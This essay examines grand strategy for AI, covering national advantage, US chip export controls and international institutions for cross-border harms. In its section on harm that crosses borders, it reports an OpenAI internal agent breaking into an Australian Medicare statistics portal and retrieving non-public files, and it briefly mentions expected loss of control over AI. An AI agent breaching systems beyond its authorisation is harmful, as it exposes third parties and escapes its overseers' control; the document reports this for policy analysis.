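# Grand strategy for AI: national interest and shared international institutions

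## What is a grand strategy, and what must one for AI decide?

A grand strategy is a state's long-term plan for using all its military, economic and diplomatic means to serve its most important ends. The best-known example is the American policy of containing the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Scholars and officials now ask what a grand strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) would look like, because the same technology can guide drones, raise a country's economic output and sift its intelligence reports.

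The central decision is how much a country should put into its own advantage in AI and how much into rules and institutions that bind every country, including itself. A government that favours advantage subsidises its own chip plants, guards its best research and cuts rivals off from its suppliers. One that favours shared rules tells other governments what it learns about dangerous systems, accepts limits on what it may build, and helps fund the bodies that check whether countries comply. Most governments do some of each and disagree about the balance.

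### What the term means

Nichols and Preston (2020), in the *Introduction* to *Rethinking American Grand Strategy*, trace the phrase in English to the 1860s, but find that few writers used it before the mid-1930s. Its use peaked in 1944. Basil Liddell Hart, a British military writer of that period, at first defined grand strategy as directing all a nation's resources toward the political object of a war. Lissner (2018), in *What Is Grand Strategy?*, quotes his fuller definition, which includes financial, diplomatic, commercial and ethical pressure. It also requires leaders to use these instruments without damaging the peace that follows.

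Lissner finds that nearly every major recent study cites two other definitions. The historian Paul Kennedy saw the core of grand strategy as leaders' ability to combine military and non-military means for the nation's long-term interests, in peacetime as much as in war. The political scientist Barry Posen called it "a state's theory about how it can best 'cause' security for itself". The word "theory" is useful because a theory can be wrong, and evidence can count against it. A government that denies chips to a rival is betting that the rival will fall behind and stay behind, while one that signs an agreement is betting that the other side will keep it.

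Kennedy and Posen differ over what grand strategy is for. The national interest is what a government takes to serve its own country's security, prosperity and values, and people disagree about what belongs in it. McCallion (2024), in *Grand strategy*, an explainer for a think tank that favours a smaller American role abroad, limits vital interests to sovereignty, territory and the safety of the population. Blackwill, in *America Revived*, a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, has a longer list, which includes the stability of world trade, financial markets, public health and cyberspace. Healthy international systems are therefore among the things an American government must protect on Blackwill's list, while on McCallion's they matter only as a means to other ends.

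Avey, Markowitz and Reardon (2018), in *Disentangling Grand Strategy*, distinguish a state's interests, which are its highest purposes, from the objectives it pursues to serve them and the tools it uses. This distinction shows how a grand strategy differs from narrower plans. A technology plan sets objectives for one technology, such as how many engineers to train. An industrial policy uses tools such as subsidies and tariffs to build up chosen industries. Neither has to explain what the country wants the technology for, what it would give up to get it, or how other countries will respond. Silove, in *Beyond the buzzword*, reports broad agreement that a grand strategy is long-term, concerns the state's highest priorities and covers military, diplomatic and economic statecraft together. A chip subsidy may be long-term, but alone it covers only a small part of that statecraft.

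The Institute for Global Politics' *Strategy and Grand Strategy in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that participants in a closed-door meeting at Columbia University found this gap in American policy. They noted that two successive administrations had dealt with minerals, electricity and computing without joining them into a coherent view of the world. They thought China's strategy had a much firmer basis.

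### Three American schools and what they want from institutions

The debate also uses three other terms. An international institution is a lasting set of rules between states, with or without an organisation to run it. A two-country treaty on naval conduct can therefore be an institution even if it has no headquarters or staff, as the World Trade Organization does. A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct that states largely follow even without a treaty. A public good is a benefit that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that is not used up when someone enjoys it. Regional peace is an example, and it has the usual problem of public goods, which is that every country in the region benefits whether or not it contributed, so each has a reason to leave the work to others.

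Most of the literature on grand strategy is about the United States, and the disagreements are mostly about means. Blackwill counts five schools, two of them nationalist, and Ashford and Lee (2025), in *New Visions for Grand Strategy*, also find a progressive camp that is still forming. Of these schools, primacy, restraint and liberal internationalism bear most directly on institutions.

Advocates of primacy want the United States to remain the world's unrivalled power and to prevent any equal from emerging. They hold that only a dominant state can supply public goods such as security and open sea lanes. Many distrust international institutions because, as Avey and colleagues explain, democracies are more likely than autocracies to obey international rules. A body that treats the two alike therefore constrains the states that uphold order but not those that challenge it. Blackwill describes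 a milder version of primacy, whose supporters would use American power to keep global institutions working. In both versions, institutions depend on American power rather than replace it. Critics answer that China is already a peer, and that allies who feel sure of American protection spend too little on defence and take too many risks.

Restraint starts from the belief that the United States is already safe, protected by two oceans and a nuclear arsenal. Its advocates would cut military commitments abroad, which in their view provoke other states to arm and draw Americans into unnecessary wars. Avey and colleagues deduce each school's positions from its underlying theory, and they describe restraint as indifferent to institutions because its theory holds that the distribution of power decides most outcomes. Blackwill, however, lists support for global trade and financial systems and for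 climate cooperation among restraint's pillars. The two accounts are compatible if restrainers think institutions help states do business with each other but can't be relied on for survival. Critics of restraint expect hostile powers to gain influence wherever the United States withdraws.

Liberal internationalists put institutions at the centre of grand strategy. They argue that a leading state should obey the rules it asks others to obey, because visible self-restraint makes its leadership acceptable. Institutions make bargains easier to strike, help members monitor one another, and reduce the temptation to free-ride. Once enough states depend on these arrangements, a rising power gains more by joining than by overturning them, so the order can last after its founder is no longer dominant. Critics cite many failures, with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 among the most prominent.

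### The inputs of AI power

To build an AI model, a developer first needs processing power, called compute, which comes mostly from advanced chips. Thousands of these chips sit in data centres, which need a great deal of electricity to run and cool them. Skilled researchers design a training procedure and run it over large collections of data. The resulting model is in effect a very large file of numbers that encodes what the system has learned. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time.

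No country holds all of this. In *AI and Grand Strategy*, a CSIS essay that argues for restraint, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen write that the United States cannot easily bring home the chip-production expertise found in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. China controls 98 percent of the world's supply of gallium, a metal used in some chips, and processes 90 percent of rare earth minerals.

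Within the United States, private firms own most of the inputs, largely because they paid for them. According to CSIS, Amazon invested $100 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025, Google $85 billion and Meta $72 billion. The total of $257 billion is about 30 percent of American defence spending that year, which Blackwill puts at $849 billion. Outside investors, including the sovereign wealth funds of Gulf states, add to this sum, and they and the firms expect a commercial return. Beijing directs its AI sector more closely, and its policy is to tie civilian development to military development.

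An American government planning for AI must therefore direct resources it does not own. It can subsidise, buy, license, forbid and persuade, but the firms have reasons to resist some of this. They want foreign customers, engineers and data, while officials who prize self-sufficiency want fewer foreign ties.

### Stating the choice

The American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that "strategy wears a dollar sign," a line McCallion quotes, but a government planning for AI must also decide how to use its knowledge, market access and freedom of action. It can use the same budget to pay for a domestic chip plant or an international team of inspectors. It can keep a discovery about how models fail secret, which may preserve a lead, or share it with other governments, which may prevent an accident. If it has a large home market, it can shut rivals out or reward countries that accept common rules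 with access. And it can keep its freedom of action or accept some limits on it in return for similar commitments from others.

These four resources differ in how easily a government can recover them after giving them up. It can offer market access this year and withdraw it the next, but it cannot take back a secret it has shared. Freedom of action falls between the two, because a state can leave an agreement, though its reputation will suffer somewhat.

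A chip ban is the clearest example of a country giving up income for national advantage. Suppose country A's firms make the best AI chips, and A imposes an export control against country B. An export control is a legal limit on selling certain goods or technology to certain foreign buyers. A's firms immediately lose their sales to B. B's developers train smaller models, or train them more slowly, until B finds another supplier or learns to make its own chips. The ban makes A poorer, so A gains an advantage only if B loses more, for long enough to matter. Some participants at the Columbia meeting favoured such controls. The group also warned that controls should be used to gain time, and that broad ones could spur the Chinese innovation they were meant to slow.

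An incident hotline belongs at the other end. Suppose one of A's uncrewed boats malfunctions and heads for one of B's warships, and B's captain cannot tell whether it is a fault or an attack. With a hotline, A's officers can call within minutes, admit the fault and explain what the boat is likely to do next. A gives up a little secrecy, because B learns something about how A's system fails. Neither side gains an advantage over the other, and both avoid a battle that neither ordered. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a precedent, and participants at the Institute for Global Politics meeting proposed something similar for autonomous systems.

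A common testing standard can serve both purposes. Suppose A and eleven other countries agree on one set of safety tests for AI models and accept one another's results. A developer that sells in all twelve countries then tests once instead of twelve times, and a small country gets evidence it could not have produced alone. If A's laboratories wrote the tests, A's firms probably pass them already, while foreign competitors must adapt. But if A writes tests that only its own firms can pass, the other countries will leave, and A will lose the shared standard along with the advantage. The Columbia participants urged the United States to take a leading part in the international bodies that set norms and technical standards for AI.

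### Is grand strategy a story told afterwards?

Some scholars doubt that governments have grand strategies at all. Richard Betts, whom Nichols and Preston quote, thinks that policy is too messy to come from a coherent plan and that grand strategy is not "what actually drives governments' actions". Others, whom Lissner reviews, argue that governments do better by adapting step by step, and credit the peaceful end of the Cold War to improvisation. King's College London's *It was grand but was it strategy* notes that the term came into general use only around the Second World War, which is odd if every state has always had a grand strategy. On this view, historians pick out past decisions that fit together and call the result a strategy.

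Nichols and Preston defend the concept of grand strategy, but they also give some of the best evidence against trusting official plans. In the eighteen months between the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the American invasion of Iraq, the Bush administration held many high-level meetings and published a thirty-one-page National Security Strategy. Yet on the eve of war, a senior Pentagon official presented a list of aims, including democratic institutions that would be a model for the region, but almost no means of achieving them. Nearly four years later, the United States had achieved only one of these aims, keeping Iraq's territory whole. In 2002 Bush also held secret meetings on AIDS in Africa, which produced a programme with realistic means. Nichols and Preston think it may prove his most enduring strategic work.

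People often answer the sceptics with Edward Luttwak's remark that all states have a grand strategy, "whether they know it or not". McCallion agrees, and adds that a strategy can exist even if it is contested or unspoken. But if a state has a grand strategy whatever it does, the term no longer distinguishes one state from another.

Silove's work suggests a better answer, because it shows that scholars use the term for three different things: detailed plans, general principles and patterns of behaviour. The sceptics are persuasive about plans, but patterns of behaviour are harder to dismiss because budgets and laws force choices that speeches do not. Lonergan and Jensen concede that grand strategy has often been an illusion, and tell readers to look instead at policy incentives and at where a state places its resources. A government would fail this test if its ministers called for an international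 agreement on AI but hired nobody who could check compliance, since that would show the agreement was a low priority.

The test needs some adjustment for AI, because private firms do so much of the spending that public budgets are weaker evidence than they would be for warships. Laws on exports, power supply, immigration and the disclosure of safety findings are often better evidence, since governments use them to decide what firms may sell, build and keep to themselves.

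## What does a country gain by leading in AI, and can it keep the lead?

Governments that put national advantage first expect some or all of four benefits from leading in AI: a stronger military, a richer economy, influence over the standards other countries follow and, in the most ambitious view, a lead so large that no rival could ever challenge it. The value of all four depends on how long the lead lasts. American limits on chip sales to China, now in their fifth year, are the main attempt to preserve a lead.

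### Military power, income and standards

Some of the military gain is already visible. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal notes that the American military used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to support operations in Iran. At the same time, the Pentagon was labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. A country whose companies lead in AI may still have to bargain with them over how its armed forces can use the technology.

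Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose measuring national power in AI much like air power, where a small force of fifth-generation jets would do well against a larger force of second-generation ones. They would count a country's available computing power and frontier models by generation, and work out how much of this the country controls itself. A country that runs ten units of compute and controls eight scores 0.8, and a foreign supplier could cut off the other two. Clancy and Naugle assume that AI becomes an instrument of national power, so their measures cannot show that it does. They do note that leading carries a risk, because data centres are large, fixed targets. Iran has targeted some with drones.

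The economic gain has two parts. The first is the income of the companies that sell AI and its inputs. Nvidia, the American firm whose chips train and run many of the leading models, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice the figure of a year earlier. It kept about 75 cents of each dollar after the cost of making its products, a margin that is hard to earn unless customers have few good alternatives. The second part is productivity, which goes to whoever uses the technology. If a hospital in Brazil pays an American company for a model that saves it a thousand hours a month, that productivity gain goes to Brazil.

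A country that leads in supplying AI can also end up setting the standards for it. Segal expects the largest AI firms to set technical and safety standards before governments do, and warns that they could cut weaker states off from models or compute in a dispute over tax. Governments can use the same dependence. Malaysia had no vote on US chip rules, but its data centres need American chips. In November 2026, days after Washington tightened the rules, Malaysia announced that data centres in the country had to comply with them. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in the country's data centres at nearly $100 billion since 2021, and reports analysts' warnings that the closer scrutiny could slow the industry.

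Such power is strongest while buyers have no other supplier. Tatlow (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security*, thinks the world may be splitting into two sets of technology, one for democracies such as the United States and one for authoritarian countries such as China. If it does, American standards will apply only where people use American chips and software.

### The argument for a decisive strategic advantage

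A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements from people who think AI could provide one and explains their reasoning.

The scenario begins with AI systems that can do most or all of the work of AI research. Human researchers then no longer limit the pace, and AI may ease other limits too, for instance by designing faster chips. Each improvement brings the next one sooner, so whoever builds such systems first, even by a small margin, pulls too far ahead for rivals to catch up. The leader then uses its AI for military research, and might develop cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, or missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. It could then stop every other AI programme by threat or force. Leopold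 Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Amadori and colleagues, writes that in a rapid enough acceleration "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

The first step has partly happened, since AI systems already write much of the code at leading laboratories. But a laboratory could hand over nearly all its programming to AI and speed up only modestly, because the remaining work, including waiting for experiments to finish on scarce chips, limits the pace of research. If AI did half of all research work instantly and the other half took as long as before, research would go twice as fast. If AI did three quarters of the work, research would go four times as fast, and going twelve times as fast would require AI to do eleven twelfths.

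Faster research alone does not make a lead grow. Suppose AI capability, on some agreed measure, doubles every year and China stays nine months behind the United States. American systems are then always about 1.7 times as capable as Chinese ones. The ratio grows only if the doubling time keeps shrinking. With the same nine-month lag, American systems would be eight times as capable if the doubling time were three months, and 512 times as capable if it were one month. Cutting the doubling time from a year to a month requires research to run twelve times as fast, so AI would have to take over at least eleven twelfths of the work. The follower must also be unable to copy the leader, because copying shortens the lag.

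Published comparisons show no runaway so far. Between mid-2025 and October 2026 the best Chinese models drew closer to the best American ones, whereas the argument predicts that a runaway would widen the gap. But public rankings cover only released models, and a runaway would probably begin with models that a laboratory kept to itself.

The military step is the least tested. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker must destroy or intercept nearly all its weapons, because even a few surviving warheads could kill millions. AI might design the necessary defences, but somebody would still have to build them. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. His argument therefore depends on a revolution in manufacturing as well as in research, and a rival could see the factories being built and act before they were finished.

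The argument also assumes that the winner can control what it has built. Amadori and colleagues describe another school of thought, which agrees about the speed of progress but expects humanity to lose control of the AI systems. If that school is right, the first country to build them gains nothing. Amadori and colleagues add that even if the winning state kept control, it is unclear whether it would stay stable at home.

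A government should therefore plan for the possibility of a decisive advantage, but current evidence does not justify staking a whole strategy on it. Segal reports that many leaders of frontier laboratories think AI could surpass people in every field within three to five years, while other researchers are more sceptical. He similarly advises Washington to prepare for more than one outcome.

### Diffusion theory: adoption matters more than invention

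The political scientist Jeffrey Ding draws almost the opposite lesson from economic history. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or the computer, which many industries can use. He argues that they shift power between countries only after they have spread through the whole economy, which usually takes decades. The country that spreads the technology furthest gains the most, even if another country invented it. Ding argues that this spread depends heavily on skills, above all on a large supply of ordinary engineers who can fit a new technology to an existing factory or office.

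Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. In explaining Britain's rise, he stresses the slow spread of iron machinery rather than cotton and a burst of inventions, which the familiar account stresses. Britain's many practical mechanics made that spread possible, while France was stronger in elite scientific training. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread through one American industry after another. In the 1980s, Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it never did because American businesses used computers across more of the economy.

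*Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, applies similar reasoning to AI. It rejects comparisons with the Manhattan Project and the moon landing because those had an end point and AI does not. On this view, the United States will not beat China simply because OpenAI's models score higher than those of Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Schools, factories and armed forces have to learn to use the models, so the article emphasises training and modernising institutions.

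A government would spend its money differently under each theory. A country with the most compute and the newest models has the most power by Clancy and Naugle's measures, but under Ding's theory it could fall behind if few of its firms outside the technology industry changed how they worked. Ding's theory is also encouraging for countries that build no frontier models. Segal finds that the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it.

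Ding's theory has two weak points when applied to AI. First, it rests on only three cases, and in each of them people had to do the adapting, which is why engineers mattered so much. AI can do some of that work itself. If a model can rewrite a firm's software and train its staff, adoption may take years rather than decades, and a shortage of engineers will hold a country back less. Second, the theory is about long-run economic power, so it is less useful for understanding a cyberattack next year, for which a government needs one very good model and a few hundred people who know how to use it.

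### How large is the American lead?

The United States has a wide lead in compute. Segal reports that in May 2025 it had about 75 percent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China had 15 percent. In 2024, American developers produced forty notable models, Chinese developers fifteen and European developers three. The American lead in talent is less secure. China trains close to half of the world's top-tier researchers, and the United States leads partly because it attracts the best of them from around the world, who could choose to work elsewhere.

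The US lead over China in AI performance is thin. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, by 9 percent in May 2026 and by 6 percent in June. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, had just reached first place in a world ranking for agentic coding, which means writing software with little supervision. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the gap at about 3 percent by October. China Daily is a state newspaper with a reason to favour small numbers, but its figure continues the trend that Bloomberg's analysts had found.

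A third way to measure the lead is in time. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind their competitors because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers.

These measures can all be right at once. Differences near the top of a test's scale look small in percentage points, but a model that scores 94% makes twice as many mistakes as one that scores 97%. Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run, which depends on its compute. A Chinese laboratory with one fifth of the chips might build a model nearly as good as the American one but be able to run far fewer copies of it. For a country that wants millions of AI agents working in its army or economy, the number of copies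 may matter more than a small difference in quality.

Falling cost is one of several things that erode a lead. The first laboratory to reach a result pays for all the failed attempts, while its followers already know the result is possible and can buy better chips for the same money. ChinaTechNews.com describes how American laboratories use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese firms work with less and accept some loss of quality.

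Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, spread the results further. Chinese developers have released many of their best models this way. American companies can use them without paying a licence fee and adapt them on their own machines. In Ding's terms this is a gain for the United States, because cheap models make adoption easier. But it hurts American laboratories, which lose sales, and a government that hoped to set standards through those laboratories' products. It also makes some American products depend on future Chinese releases.

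In distillation, a developer sends many thousands of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the replies. The stronger model's owner can close suspicious accounts, but distillation is hard to prevent because the owner cannot keep answers secret while selling them to the public. A spy could get the result of the whole training effort even faster by copying the finished model, but would still need chips to run it.

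Chips are much harder to copy than files, and few companies can make the best ones. American policy therefore relies mostly on them.

### Chip export controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, under rules written by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes what followed as a steady expansion "in fits and starts". The aim was to keep Chinese companies from getting the compute they need for frontier models, for military or civilian use.

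In January 2025, during the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule (unrelated to Ding's theory), which would have extended the system to the whole world. The rule would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to American chips and required licences to export the weights of certain models. According to the trade-law note *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the purpose was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving large chip clusters to countries that accepted security conditions. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, but that month, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The administration promised a replacement, and for the next eighteen months companies were unsure which parts still applied.

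Policy on individual chips changed just as often. In April 2025 Washington began to require a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), from a Chinese business news outlet, calls the requirement a bargaining chip in the tariff dispute and notes that Nvidia's products then disappeared from the Chinese market for a time. Later that year, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. In January 2026 BIS began to review applications one by one. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries reporting by Reuters, adds that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Washington also imposed a 25 percent tariff on chips that entered the United States on their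 way from Taiwan to China.

In mid-July a Commerce official said that chip deliveries to China had begun but were very limited. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason. By then Beijing had also become an obstacle. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not approve large-scale imports, although several big internet companies had each obtained around 10,000.

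Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them abroad. Under the old rules, a firm in Shanghai that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could pay to use one in Malaysia. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplied Chinese customers this way, and American officials suspect that it also diverted chips to China itself. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. According to Caixin, Singapore has barred Megaspeed's former head from the country but has not prosecuted her. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to her. The board reinstated him eleven days later, after hearing from senior American officials.

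On 16 November, during this affair, BIS filed a rule against remote access, which took effect three days later. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS counts compute as significant if it exceeds the equivalent of roughly 760 H200s. It adds linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites. Operators already above the limit had 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

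The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion. Buyers with American parent companies can qualify for an exemption. The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The United States has thus tightened its controls on chips while giving up one on the models trained with them. The control on weights would have stopped law-abiding exporters but done little to prevent theft.

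### Did the controls work?

The controls are worthwhile only if China loses more from them than the United States does, and so far Nvidia's losses look bearable. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China, about 2 percent of its revenue for the quarter, and it doubled in size within a year while largely shut out of the Chinese market. Its sales to China would surely have been far larger without the controls. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are one indication of how much larger. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all of them, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of its usual price, so either Nvidia recorded most of those sales in other quarters or the reported number is too high.

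The best evidence that the controls hurt China is how hard its companies have tried to get around them. They rented chips in Southeast Asia and, if the suspicions about Megaspeed are right, bought smuggled ones. They would have had little reason to do so if Chinese suppliers had offered enough good chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, would produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year, a third of the number that Reuters later reported in Hong Kong. The five-to-one ratio in compute is also consistent with the controls having worked, although the United States had more money and an earlier start, and would probably have led without them.

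Those who think the controls failed note that the performance gap between models shrank to its lowest recorded level in the fourth year of restrictions. Scarcity gave Chinese laboratories a strong reason to do more with fewer chips, and methods that save compute remain useful when chips become plentiful. Supporters can reply that the gap might have closed sooner with free access to Nvidia's products, and Ahmed's forecast of a nine-month lag suggests that the shortage may now be holding Chinese developers back. Neither side can settle the dispute from the rankings, because no one can observe what would have happened without the controls.

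The charge that the controls sped up China's switch to its own chips is easier to examine, because Washington relaxed them for most of 2026. If the controls were driving the switch, the offer of H200s should have slowed it. Instead, Beijing limited imports, even though Chinese companies were short of compute. Perhaps the Chinese government had learned from four years of restrictions never to rely on an American licence again. Its own limits on mineral exports show that it had also learned to use other countries' dependence on China. Or perhaps it had wanted self-sufficiency all along. Either way, the offer did not win back the Chinese market, which weakens the commercial argument that relaxing the rules would keep China dependent on American technology through sales.

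Enforcement has been the weakest part of the policy. The rule against remote access may have come more than two years after the Megaspeed investigation began, and Trump suggested that his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. A government that also wants a trade truce will be tempted to use its controls in bargaining. The new rule applies only when a seller knows who will use the chips, which gives careless sellers a reason not to ask. Congress is considering stronger measures, including a system to track individual chips and pressure on the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

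The controls have probably kept China short of chips, but its models are not far behind. A delay of some months could be worth almost any sacrifice if a decisive strategic advantage is near. But if Ding is right, the delay is worth little unless the United States uses the time to adopt AI widely across its economy. For that it needs customers, suppliers and partners abroad, including the countries whose data centres it has just made subject to licensing.

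## What do shared institutions give a country that it cannot get alone?

A government can subsidise chips, license exports and police domestic laboratories on its own. But it has no authority over a foreign company whose AI breaks into its computers, or over a rival that refuses to slow down. It needs other governments to cooperate on those problems, and political scientists have argued since the 1980s about when self-interested governments will cooperate.

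### Why self-interested states build institutions

The classic optimistic answer comes from *After Hegemony* (1984), by the American political scientist Robert Keohane. He accepted most of what the pessimists believed, including that no authority stands above states and that each state looks after itself. But he argued that such states would still build institutions, because without them they miss bargains that would leave them all better off.

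The reasoning comes from economics. The owner of a good used car knows it is good, but a buyer can't tell and offers less in case it is a dud. The owner keeps the car, and a sale both wanted never happens. Both acted sensibly, but they lacked a way for the buyer to trust the seller, such as a dealer with a reputation to lose.

Keohane also gave the example of a paint factory whose soot dirties the washing at a laundry. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to dry its clothes indoors. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that the factory will clean up even if the law allows it to pollute, because the laundry can pay it, say, $15,000 to do so and both end up better off. On this view, the law affects only who pays for the cleanup. Coase assumed clear legal liability, perfect information and bargaining that costs nothing. Countries have none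 of these, so they cannot rely on bargaining alone to resolve every cross-border nuisance. Keohane therefore argued that governments build institutions to supply some of these missing conditions.

Institutions make bargaining easier. Twelve countries would need 66 agreements to settle a matter pair by pair, but only one under common rules. The next matter is easier still to settle because the staff, meetings and principles are already in place. Governments can also trade a concession on one issue for a favour on another more easily when the same officials handle both. Members learn more about one another's conduct, and their reputations start to matter. Under the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, a discriminatory tariff was a violation that justified retaliation and affected the offender's dealings on many issues beyond the product concerned.

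Keohane did not expect such arrangements to produce much law. He called them "often weak and fragile" and compared them to unenforceable understandings among a few large firms in one industry. He also warned that bargaining can become too easy. When three or more parties can regroup freely, a new coalition may always tempt a member away from the current one, so no agreement lasts. AI diplomacy may have a mild form of this problem. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a United Nations advisory body that found hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles, and a separate count of 47 proposals for new AI institutions. Only a few states participate continuously in the most significant work.

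### Harm that crosses borders

AI developed in one country can harm people in another in several ways. An AI agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps, may accidentally break into computers abroad. A criminal or a spy may misuse a model built by a company in a third country. A developer may publish a model's weights, which nobody can then recall, so one company's decision exposes everyone. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) orders the dangers by how soon they are expected, following a scheme of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei: first cyberattacks and mass misinformation, then biological weapons, and finally systems that nobody can control. In each case, the developer's country collects the income while other countries bear part of the damage.

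Australia has had the clearest case of an accident so far. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, OpenAI was using an internal agent to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI later said the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

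OpenAI's security team had recorded its agent's hack of Medicare by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2.42 am on 10 September, using an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the message until the following afternoon, and the Prime Minister's office heard only after nine days. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, raised the matter in a speech at the United Nations, and that the incident may have affected three other government systems. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes his complaint that the company took "way too long" to tell his government.

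The delay lasted 92 days. Up to 54 of them passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, at least 29 between the record and the email, and nine inside the Australian government. A duty to notify within 72 hours of discovery would have removed most of the 29, and adding an agreed round-the-clock contact office would have removed most of the nine. OpenAI could have shortened the first 54 only by monitoring its agents more closely as they worked.

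All of Coase's conditions were missing. No treaty obliged OpenAI or the American government to tell Australia. OpenAI had information that Australia lacked, and the two had no agreed channel for such news, so the company used what amounted to a channel for general suggestions. Keohane observed that under sovereignty, whoever suffers a cross-border nuisance has to bear the burden, and Australia was in the laundry's position. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), advises the government to keep encouraging AI firms to set up research and safety work in Australia to gain leverage over them, which resembles the laundry's offer to pay. The department called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" and expects more incidents.

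Australia has also turned to national law. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government plans a safety regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents "rapidly". Albanese called the breach's direct effects minor but thought the next breach's might not be. Legislation is due in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the government has accepted the review's recommendations, but that they create no reporting duty themselves and set no start date.

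National law should work fairly well on OpenAI, which wants Australian customers. But The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the safeguards will bind companies "when operating in Australia", and the agent that broke into the portal was an internal system that OpenAI was not offering to Australians. A developer with no Australian business could ignore the law. Smaller countries have even less leverage. Many heads of government could not get OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the telephone, as Albanese could. Their countries would gain most from what Natorski, following the political scientist John Ruggie, calls generalised principles, which are rules that set proper conduct for a whole class of cases, whoever is involved.

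Governments have accepted a duty like this before. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, which the Soviet Union had been slow to admit, they adopted a convention that requires states to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. An AI version would need the cooperation of the developer's home government, which may be reluctant. Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that states often prefer to rely on powerful companies rather than restrain them, because the companies add to national power. The United States would have to let other countries learn about American failures. In return, it would be told promptly when a Chinese or French AI agent had been inside an American hospital's network. It cannot guarantee such warnings by spending more on AI.

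### Standards, warnings and limits

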